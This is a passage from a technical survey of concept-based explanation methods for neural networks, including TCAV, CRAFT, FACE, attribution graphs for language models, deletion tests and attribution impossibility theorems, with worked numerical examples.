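Other language models with built-in explanations use units other than named concepts. Backpack language models (Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) attach several interpretable sense vectors to each token. PRISM (Ley and colleagues, 2026) forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Madsen and colleagues note that both are substantially smaller than Steerling-8B.

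B-cos language models help explain the part of the computation that Steerling-8B leaves opaque. In *B-cos LM* (2025), Wang, Rao and colleagues convert pretrained language models to the bias-free B-cos design while fine-tuning them for a task. The resulting explanations trace contributions through the whole network to the input tokens but, like the pixel maps of B-cos image classifiers, they don't include concepts. Placing a concept layer inside such a network, as FaCT does for images, would make it possible to trace the output to concepts and those concepts to input tokens. Steerling-8B's concept module would have to be modified for this, because its sigmoid function turns an input of zero into an activation of 0.5, which would act like a bias.

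## Extracting concepts from a finished network

Explaining a classifier already in use requires a post-hoc method, which looks for concepts in the network's activations without changing the network. An engineer first finds directions in a layer's activation space that represent concepts, then estimates how much each concept matters for a logit, and finally shows where each concept appears in the input. The choices at these three steps are mostly independent, so the engineer can combine one method's concepts with another's importance estimate.

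### Concept directions from labelled examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) present testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user choose the concept. To find out whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs. Some experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network and fits a linear boundary between their activations at one layer, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues later did for their post-hoc bottlenecks. The concept activation vector has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the striped side.

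A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of images, so even a random collection of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from the value expected by chance. This test doesn't show that the vector represents the concept the user intended. When Kim and colleagues used a vector trained on pictures of the concept "CEO" to sort photographs of stripes, the three best matches were pinstripes, apparently because the vector represented business clothing.

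### Concept directions without labels

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds concepts one class at a time and needs no concept labels. It starts from all images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to understand the network rather than the labels. It cuts these images into crops, enlarges each crop to the normal input size and records the activations at one layer, averaged over the grid positions.

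Stacking the activations of n crops gives a matrix A with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates it as

A ≈ U Vᵀ, with no negative entries in U or V

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds the concept activations for one crop. ReLU activations are never negative, and the non-negativity constraint means that concepts can only add to one another, not cancel. People name a concept by looking at the crops that activate it most. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, so the network had also picked up features of the people who use chain saws.

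To explain a new image with activation vector a, CRAFT keeps V fixed and searches for the non-negative concept activations u that bring Vu closest to a.

The deepest layers can merge several concepts into one that nobody can name. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that activate the merged concept most and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested these sub-concepts by asking volunteers to find the odd one out among five crops. Non-experts succeeded 67% of the time with sub-concepts and 61% with the original concepts. Machine learning experts scored 75% and 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

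*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that NMF and several other extraction methods all look for the U and V that make UVᵀ as close to A as possible, and differ only in their constraints.

| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each activation vector belongs to one concept | Cannot represent wheels and yellow paint in the same crop |
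| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions are at right angles | Lowest reconstruction error, but can produce negative values that never occur after ReLU |
| NMF | No negative values | Represents combinations of parts |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An encoder network computes U, with few nonzero entries per row | Handles new inputs without a search |

On the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means, where 0 is perfect. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data, the concepts NMF found also varied much less from subset to subset than those PCA found. They recommend NMF for these reasons.

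An SAE usually has one dictionary of thousands of entries for all classes, whereas the NMF methods often use about 25 concepts per class. When an SAE is applied post hoc, the layers above still receive the original activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An explanation that lists only dictionary entries therefore omits part of what the network used, and Gao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 suggests that this part can be important. Researchers also compare SAEs with random baselines, because sparse, nameable entries do not prove that the SAE has found something the network learned.

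### How often a concept helps, and by how much

For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes how fast the zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction v:

derivative = (gradient of the logit with respect to the activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive. If it is positive for 83 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.83. Kim and colleagues expect a meaningless vector to score near 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means that the concept usually counts against the class.

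The score measures how often the concept helps, but not by how much. In one network, the 83 positive derivatives might all be 2 and the 17 negative ones −0.1, for an average of 1.64. In another, the positive derivatives might be 0.01 and the negative ones −1, for an average of −0.16. Both networks have a TCAV score of 0.83, although more stripes would lower the average zebra logit in the second. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, a 2021 paper on attacks against concept-based tools, uses a version of the score that averages the derivatives, which would give these two networks different scores.

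Neither version depends directly on how much of the concept is in the photograph. A zebra standing behind a wall can have a large derivative for "striped" with hardly a stripe visible. Multiplying by the concept activation corrects this:

importance of concept i = uᵢ × (derivative of the logit with respect to uᵢ)

This is gradient times activation, which assumes that the logit will keep changing at its current rate until the concept is gone. For the earlier logit of 10 × wheel × yellow, it gives each concept a score of 10. Each score matches the effect of removing that concept alone, but together they add up to 20, twice the logit of 10.

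Gradients in large networks are noisy, and Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that the noise gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT therefore estimates importance with Sobol indices, which need no gradients. It multiplies every concept activation by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector from the results and runs the layers above. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of a concept is

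(average variance in the output when only this concept varies) / (variance in the output when all concepts vary)

The formula gives wheel and yellow an index of 4/7, or 0.57, each when applied to their product. The two indices sum to more than 1 because the interaction between the concepts counts towards both. A concept that the upper layers don't use has an index of zero. In deletion tests, Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV scores did. But an index has no sign, and it is a share of the variance, not of the logit.

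### What changes at the last layer

In most image classifiers the penultimate layer connects to the logits through fixed weights. If w is the weight vector for "school bus" and vᵢ the direction of concept i, the logit splits as follows:

logit = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + (a − â) · w + bias

where â is the reconstruction of a from the concepts. With invented numbers for one photograph:

| Part | Activation | Direction · w | Contribution | Total Sobol index |
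|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| Cargo bed | 1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.4 | |
| Bias | | | 0.1 | |
| Logit | | | 4.0 | |

Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that gradient times activation, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give optimal estimates of concept importance at this layer, as judged by three tests. Occlusion removes one concept and records the drop in the logit. RISE masks concepts at random and averages the logit over the runs that keep a given concept. Of the three tests, deletion removes concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the logit falls, while insertion adds them back to an empty activation. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates their summed importance with the change in the logit.

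The result is correct and easy to check. Because the concepts' contributions add up, removing "wheel" lowers the logit by 4.0 regardless of which other concepts have already been removed. Removing the concepts with the largest contributions first therefore lowers the logit as fast as possible. Gradient times activation and occlusion both equal the contribution, as does Integrated Gradients with a starting point of zero, because the gradient is constant along the path. The paper's appendix gives half the contribution for Integrated Gradients, which appears to be an error, but halving every score changes neither the order nor the correlation. RISE gives half the contribution plus the same constant for every concept, so it also ranks the concepts correctly, although its scores don't add up to the logit.

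When the logit is a sum, a concept's Sobol index, which is not among the four, is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For the concepts in the table, this puts "cargo bed" ahead of "yellow", although "cargo bed" lowers the logit. TCAV relies on the gradient alone, which ranks "yellow" above "wheel" because it leaves out the activations. The gradient is also the same for every image at this layer, so the TCAV score for any single concept vector can only be 0 or 1 (unless the derivative is exactly zero).

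The table also shows that an exact decomposition doesn't require a network built around concepts. Wherever the path from the chosen layer to the logit is linear, a post-hoc method can split the original network's logit into contributions from the concepts it extracts, plus a residual for the reconstruction error. An SAE on the penultimate layer gives the same kind of split, with another constant from the decoder's offset. FaCT's B-cos networks would allow such a split at earlier layers too, if the upper layers still received the original activation.

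Unlike inserting the concepts into the network, this approach keeps the original classifier, but it leaves a residual. It is also unclear whether it meets nativeness, one of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions, because the network computes its logits from a and never uses u. A different dictionary would split the same logit just as exactly into other concepts, so the exactness of the sum is no reason to prefer either dictionary.

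### Where a concept appears in the image

A TCAV score describes a whole class and doesn't point to any part of a photograph. CRAFT can produce a heat map for each concept, but this takes some work because most heat-map methods need the derivative of the concept activations with respect to the pixels, and CRAFT finds those activations by search rather than with a formula.

Fel, Picard and colleagues solve this with the implicit function theorem. The best u for a given a satisfies a known set of equations. If a changes slightly, u has to change so that the equations still hold, and this determines the derivative of u with respect to a. Backpropagation then passes derivatives back through the layers to the pixels. A method without gradients can instead cover part of the image and repeat the search for u.

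In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heat map did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants", each with its own map. The researchers suggest that people clearing snow often wear ski pants, which is a plausible explanation, but the maps are only as reliable as the heat-map method behind them. FaCT instead divides a concept activation exactly among the pixels (apart from the positional embeddings in its vision transformer).

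The CRAFT paper also tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's output on new images. In a husky-or-wolf task designed to reveal a bias, participants who had studied CRAFT explanations scored 1.53 times as high as those who had seen none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heat-map method. For classifying leaves, the ratios were 1.15 for CRAFT and 1.13 for the best heat-map method. For telling red foxes from kit foxes, CRAFT's ratio was 0.87, meaning its explanations made people's predictions worse.

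### FACE: fitting the concepts to the predictions

Minimising the reconstruction error penalises all errors of the same size equally, but only the part of an error that lies along w affects the logit. Two reconstructions with equally large errors can therefore lead to different predictions. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show in *FACE* that reconstruction errors do change predictions in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the penultimate activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

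FACE adds a second term to the NMF objective:

½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the network's class probabilities for the original activations and q those for the reconstructions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. Gradient descent updates U and V in turn and sets any negative entries to zero. With this term, every "train" image kept its correct label.

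The method's guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total change in the probabilities:

sum of |p − q| over all classes ≤ √(2 × KL)

No single class can change by more than half of this total. The last column below gives this limit for the average KL values in the paper.

| Images | Network | KL with CRAFT | KL with FACE | Limit on average change in a class probability with FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
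| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 33 points |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 33 points |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 48 points |
| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 38 points |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 10 points |
| CelebA (faces) | MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 10 points |

The guarantee is weak except on the face images, where the networks had only four classes. It is also not specific to FACE, because the inequality applies to any reconstruction whose KL has been measured. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, CRAFT's KL gives a limit of 35 points, close to FACE's 33. The evidence for FACE is its lower measured KL in all six comparisons, often by a wide margin.

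Bhusal and colleagues also claim that a small KL makes the predictions respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts. This doesn't follow, because the KL compares the predictions from the original activation with those from its reconstruction and doesn't measure what happens when someone edits a concept. At the penultimate layer, the logits are linear in the concepts with or without the extra term.

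FACE also scored higher than CRAFT when concepts were deleted in order of importance, at 0.891 against 0.752 on ImageNet with ResNet-34. All of these results come from correctly classified images, so they don't show how well FACE explains a network's mistakes. The weight λ needs tuning for each dataset. In one set of experiments it was 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO but 10⁵ for the faces.

FACE's concepts can look less sensible than CRAFT's. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. That is a useful discovery if the classifier does rely on faces, but the researchers did not test how well people understand FACE's concepts. FACE explains classes rather than single images, and the researchers developed it only for convolutional networks.

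### Attribution graphs for language models

The last-layer method explains little about a language model, because most of the interesting computation happens many layers earlier. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to follow concepts from layer to layer, and applied them to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP blocks, which are small networks applied at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, which receives the input of an MLP block and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned directions. An SAE would instead rewrite the activations between the attention layers and MLP blocks. The transcoder's entries, which they call features, are named after training, mostly by people. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute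 to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives the replacement model. The best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Errors still accumulate from layer to layer, which makes the replacement model a poor substitute on its own.

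Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for a particular prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences back as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the scale factors in the normalisation layers. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

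With these parts frozen, features influence one another linearly. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output token. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the edges arriving at t add up to its input before the activation function. The edges into a logit split it in the same way.

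In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general. Another runs from the name through features for Michael Jordan and for basketball.

### How much of the output a graph explains

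Adding the error terms makes the match exact by definition, so an exact match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Suppose the edges into the "basketball" logit total 10, of which 6 come from features, 1 from prompt tokens and 3 from error nodes. Then 30% of the direct input is unexplained, and it can't be traced further back because error nodes have no incoming edges. The features that contribute the 6 may also have received part of their input from earlier error nodes, which would make the true gap larger.

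The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers make it readable by pruning the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by a further 20%.

The explanation also omits the frozen attention patterns. A graph shows what information moved from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Jordan". When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly through attention.

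A local replacement model can match the original model's output but compute it differently. To test for this, researchers change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features handles the last digits and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

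They describe such results as broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. This standard is looser than Madsen and colleagues' agreement, which requires the score to predict the size of the effect. The edits also fall short of validity because they set features to the negative of their original activations, a value that no feature can take in normal operation.

### Work since the first attribution graphs

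The method has become easier to use outside Anthropic. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users edit features, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides tools for training cross-layer transcoders.

Reading a graph still takes a lot of labour, because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes that researchers have to sort into groups with a shared role. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that worked for all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses clustering to reduce the manual work, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions.

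*ADAG* also avoids the transcoder's error. Its experiments use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, so nothing is reconstructed and the graph has no error nodes. They change how gradients flow backwards but leave the forward computation intact. The graph still omits neurons whose attributions fall below a threshold. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the explanation depends more heavily on how well the neurons are grouped.

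Other researchers have extended the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate transcoder for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts text and images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one layer, position and step, so a single graph can't explain a whole image.

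## Testing whether a concept's score predicts the effect of removing it

Researchers check a ranking of concepts by removing the concepts from a network one after another and recording how fast the logit falls. This deletion test works for both contributions and importance estimates, but it only checks whether the concepts are in the right order. To find out whether a score of 1.4 for "wheel" means that removing "wheel" lowers the logit by 1.4, researchers have to compare the score with the measured effect.

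### Running a deletion test

A typical test has five steps.

1. Choose a layer, a set of concepts and a sample of images. Every scoring method has to rank the same concepts, or the result will also reflect differences between dictionaries.
2. Decide which value replaces a removed concept's activation: zero, the concept's average, or its value on another image.
3. For each image, score the concepts for the predicted class and sort them from highest to lowest.
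4. Remove the top concept, run the layers above and record the logit. Then remove the next concept as well, and continue down the list.
5. Plot the logit against the number of concepts removed, averaged over the images. Repeat with the competing methods' scores and with a random order.

An insertion test starts with every concept removed and adds them back, highest score first, so a good ranking makes the logit rise quickly.

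Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 3 and 1 to a logit of 8 through a linear path. The order of removal changes the curve as follows:

| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Random (mean of all orders) | 8 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Smallest first | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4.75 |

A lower average means a better ranking. The curve depends only on the order, so scores of 400, 2 and 1 would produce the same result as the correct scores of 4, 3 and 1.

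The curve also doesn't isolate each concept's effect when concepts interact. For the earlier logit of 10 × wheel × yellow, with both activations at 1, removing either concept first lowers the logit from 10 to 0. Removing the other concept then changes nothing, although removing it alone would also have lowered the logit to 0.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is the simplest value to substitute for a concept's activation, and most concepts in a sparse autoencoder are usually at zero anyway. Substituting the average instead helps show what sets a particular photograph apart from a typical one, but the average can be a value that never occurs. For example, a concept that is active at strength 5 in one image out of a hundred, and at zero in the rest, has an average of 0.05, and perhaps no image activates it that weakly.

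A value from another image always occurs in practice, but the researcher has to repeat the edit with many images to get a stable result. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses a related measure. It trains a layer whose axes line up with named concepts and defines a concept's importance as the ratio of a "switched loss" to the original loss. The paper compares this ratio to classical variable importance, which shuffles one variable's values among the examples. Concepts that don't matter to a class score near 1. For example, "airplane" scores near 1 for the class "bedroom" and much higher for "airfield". The ratio describes a whole class and doesn't show whether the concept raised or lowered the logit for a particular image.

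A concept's score can only predict the effect of the edit it was designed for. Suppose the concept "yellow" has an activation of 0.9, an average activation of 0.3 and a weight of 2 in a linear label predictor. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 1.8, while setting it to the average lowers the logit by 1.2. A score computed relative to zero would therefore overstate the effect of replacing the activation with its average, even though the predictor is linear.

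### Baselines and the choice of layer

Removing concepts in random order shows how fast the logit falls when the ranking contains no information. Almost any damage to a layer lowers accuracy, so removing random directions helps check whether the concepts themselves matter. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) removes a concept either by masking the parts of the image where it is active or by zeroing the layer weights with large components along its direction. It compares the loss of accuracy from zeroing weights with the loss from dropping random directions. Masking also removes everything else in that part of the image. Zeroing weights avoids this, but it changes how the network processes every image.

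In the CRAFT experiments, Fel, Picard and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images with five random seeds. Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV scores did, both when the concepts came from NMF and when they came from other factorisation methods.

The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied deletion, insertion and the removal of random groups of concepts to four blocks of a ResNet-50. Importance estimates were more faithful in blocks closer to the output, where less nonlinear computation remains. The paper therefore recommends extracting concepts from the penultimate layer and scoring them with Integrated Gradients. This is sound advice for someone who only needs concepts from late layers. However, several simple methods are already optimal at the penultimate layer, so a good result there is weak evidence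 that a method is accurate earlier in the network.

### FaCT's deletion test

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They compared rankings of the same concepts at the same layer by contribution, saliency (the gradient of the logit with respect to a concept's activation) and Sobol index. They tracked the logit of the top class. They also tracked overall accuracy, because all classes share FaCT's concepts.

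Contributions gave the steepest drops on both measures, in DenseNet-121 and in ResNet-50. The advantage was larger at earlier layers, where the estimates have to account for more nonlinear computation. The paper shows these results only as curves, so readers must judge the size of the advantage by eye. It doesn't state which value replaced a deleted concept, though zero is the natural choice for a sparse autoencoder.

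The Sobol estimates were at a disadvantage because they require so much computation. The estimator draws random designs, each of which needs about one run of the upper layers per concept. CRAFT uses 32 designs, which is feasible with a few dozen concepts per class. FaCT's dictionaries are far larger, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only four designs, and even those took more than 32,000 runs per image. Some of the advantage over Sobol indices may therefore come from noise in the estimates. The comparison still shows that Sobol indices are impractical for a dictionary of this size.

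Saliency leaves out a concept's activation, so it can rank an inactive concept first even though deleting that concept changes nothing. In the last block of ResNet-50, at most 784 of the 16,384 concepts can be active on one image, so at least 95% are inactive. FaCT's test doesn't include gradient times activation, which would have been a stronger baseline. That method gives inactive concepts a score of zero, and it is one of the methods that Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved optimal when the path to the logit is linear.

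At the second of the four blocks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because they removed the always-active concepts that probably represent the average activation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign of faithfulness, and it shows that the contributions identified concepts with a large influence. But the later layers had never received activations without their average, so the unfamiliar input may have caused the collapse as much as the loss of evidence for the class did.

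They therefore repeated the test at early layers of both networks without deleting these concepts. The sudden collapse disappeared, and contributions still gave the steepest curves. This second test is better evidence for FaCT's ranking because its result doesn't depend on a few concepts needed for every image.

### When an exact sum mispredicts an effect

The deletion test doesn't show whether the sizes of the contributions are right. Contributions can sum exactly to the output and still differ from the effect of removing each concept, as in the B-cos unit from the section on FaCT. With weights (0.8, 0.6) and activations of 3 for "wheel" and 4 for "yellow", the unit's output is 4.608 and "yellow" contributes 2.304, but removing "yellow" lowers the output by 2.688.

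The gap can be much larger. With weights (1, 0), the unit has no weight on "yellow". The dot product is 3 and the input has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. All of this output comes from "wheel", and "yellow" contributes 0. Without "yellow", the input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3.

| Unit | Output | Contribution of "yellow" | Output without "yellow" | Change |
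|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, weights (0.8, 0.6) | 4.608 | 2.304 | 1.920 | −2.688 |
| B-cos, weights (1, 0) | 1.800 | 0 | 3.000 | +1.200 |
| Linear, weights (0.8, 0.6) | 4.800 | 2.400 | 2.400 | −2.400 |

In the linear unit, removing a concept lowers the output by exactly its contribution. In a B-cos network, this holds if the cosine factors are frozen at their original values. Running the network again after the removal can change every cosine factor above the edit, so the actual drop may differ from the contribution.

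The ranking can be wrong too. Suppose the activation of "yellow" in the first unit is 4.2 instead of 4. "Yellow" now contributes 2.402 and "wheel" 2.288, so "yellow" ranks first. But removing "yellow" lowers the output by 2.770, while removing "wheel" lowers it by 3.178. A method that ranks "wheel" first would therefore do better in a deletion test on this unit.

FaCT's upper layers contain many such units, and their errors may add up or cancel. Its deletion curves suggest that the contributions rank concepts well in practice, but they don't show how far a typical contribution is from the effect of removing the concept. A researcher can find out by removing one active concept for a given image, running the upper layers, recording the change in the logit and restoring the concept before removing the next. In the last block this takes at most 784 runs per image, far fewer than the Sobol estimates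 needed.

The researcher can then check whether the predicted and observed changes differ by no more than a tolerance, as Madsen and colleagues require for agreement. The error is 0.384 (8% of the output) for the first B-cos unit in the table and 1.2 (67%) for the second. A correlation between contributions and effects is less informative, because it would stay the same if every contribution were halved. The test that removes random groups of concepts has this weakness.

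Madsen and colleagues' evaluation plan includes checking whether interventions change the logit as predicted, but none of the four interpretability metrics they track during Steerling-8B's training measures this.

### The impossibility theorems

The product and B-cos examples show single cases in which scores add up but mispredict an edit. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, show that a large family of methods can fail this way for any input. They concern input features, such as pixels or the columns of a table, and methods with two properties. A method is complete if

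score₁ + score₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over a baseline

where f is the model, x is the input and the baseline is a chosen example or set of examples. It is linear if, whenever f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score of each feature equals the score it would get if its own term were the whole model.

A user sees only the scores and has to choose between two claims about the model near x, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers the output. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other claim is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all models that fit the claim, and prove that

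specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer gets 1 on one and 0 on the other. No rule for interpreting complete and linear scores can guarantee a better trade-off than these.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near x but receive the same score. For example, suppose there is only one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, so the score is f(1) − f(0). One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Another's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Both models receive a score of 1, but raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A third model's output starts at 1, dips to 0.5 halfway and climbs back to 1 at the input. Its score is 0, although its output changes as fast at the input as the other two models'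 outputs do.

With more features, the same construction uses a model that depends on only one of them. Linearity and completeness force the other features' scores to zero, so the feature the model depends on gets the whole difference from the baseline.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. When the baseline is the training data, one example outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that follow any chosen curve near x and vary freely elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

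A worst case over all possible models may not tell us much about the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random. The image results therefore don't show how well the methods would predict the effect of removing an entire concept.

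### Whether the theorems reach concept contributions

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss concept models, but we can check their conditions on these models by treating the concept activations as the features and the layers above them as the function.

In a linear bottleneck, the contributions satisfy both definitions for a baseline of zero activations, because they sum to the logit minus the bias, and the bias is the logit when every activation is zero. The theorem still doesn't apply, because linear functions are too simple to include the models that its proof constructs. Even so, a contribution predicts only the effect of removing a concept. If "cargo bed" has an activation of zero, its contribution is zero, but raising the activation to 1 changes the logit by the concept's weight. To predict the effect of such a correction, a user needs the weight as well as the contribution.

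Some bottlenecks have a nonlinear label predictor, such as the three-layer network that Koh and colleagues used for knee X-rays. If the predictor is flexible enough, the theorem applies in full to SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores for its concepts. It also applies to these methods at an early layer of an ordinary ReLU network.

FaCT is a less obvious case. Its contributions sum to the logit, which is zero when every concept is inactive, so they are complete for that one baseline. They don't fit the definition of linearity well, because linearity is defined for scores that depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. FaCT's contributions come from the matrices inside the network, so two networks that compute the same function could in principle divide the same logit differently among their concepts.

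The richness condition also fails for a network made only of bias-free B-cos units, because doubling all its inputs doubles its output. If its logit depends on "yellow" alone, the logit must be proportional to "yellow" and can't follow an arbitrary curve.

FaCT's contributions fall outside the theorem, but they can still be unreliable. For example, suppose two B-cos units have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both receive an activation of 3 for the first concept and 4 for the second, "yellow". "Yellow" contributes 0 to both outputs, but removing it raises the first from 1.8 to 3 and lowers the second from −1.8 to −3. So we can't tell from the score of "yellow" alone whether removing it will raise or lower the output.

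Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs can be needed for their alternative, which is to run the model repeatedly. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model is sensitive to changes of up to 5% in ten features. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, because the method has to search all combinations of their values. Testing the removal of one concept takes far fewer runs, since one run measures the effect of one specified edit.

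### Edits that take the network into unfamiliar states

A measured effect can be misleading if the edit fails the condition of validity, because the network was never trained on states like the edited one. Madsen and colleagues criticize common replacements for input tokens, such as zero vectors and random tokens, for this reason.

Deletion tests are prone to this problem because the edits accumulate. A school bus may lack only its "wheel" concept after one removal, but after a hundred, the layers above receive a few leftover concepts that no photograph would produce on their own. Insertion tests have the same problem at the start of the curve, when few concepts are present. Agreement between the first steps of a deletion curve and the last steps of an insertion curve is therefore more convincing than either curve as a whole.

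Some methods produce unfamiliar activations even before anyone deletes a concept. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest real activation. On ResNet-50, the average was 0.36 for PCA and 0.29 for both NMF and K-means. On EfficientNetV2, it was 2.44 for PCA, 1.98 for NMF and 1.76 for K-means. K-means stays close because it replaces each activation with the centre of a cluster of real ones. A researcher could compute the same distance after each deletion and end the curve once the distance exceeds those among ordinary images.

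Another remedy is Madsen and colleagues' rule that edited activations must stay within the observed range. If a concept is active in every image, its activation can't be set to zero, only lowered to the smallest value observed. Limits on individual concepts still allow strange combinations. For example, "wheel", "window" and "yellow" are each absent from many photographs, but few photographs show a school bus with none of them.

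Training can also make the edits familiar, as the random corrections do in concept embedding models and the masked tokens do in Steerling-8B. The familiar mask allows Madsen and colleagues to define the importance of an input token as

logit with the token − logit with the mask in its place

The paper estimates this quantity with Integrated Gradients, but one extra run of the model per token would measure it directly. A 200-word prompt would take a few hundred runs.

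Masking a word, even with a familiar mask, doesn't measure everything the word contributes. If the prompt mentions a "yellow school bus" and the mask covers "school", the model can probably guess the missing word from "yellow" and "bus". The effect of masking it will then be small even if the model relies on the idea of a school bus.

### Benchmarks with known concept effects

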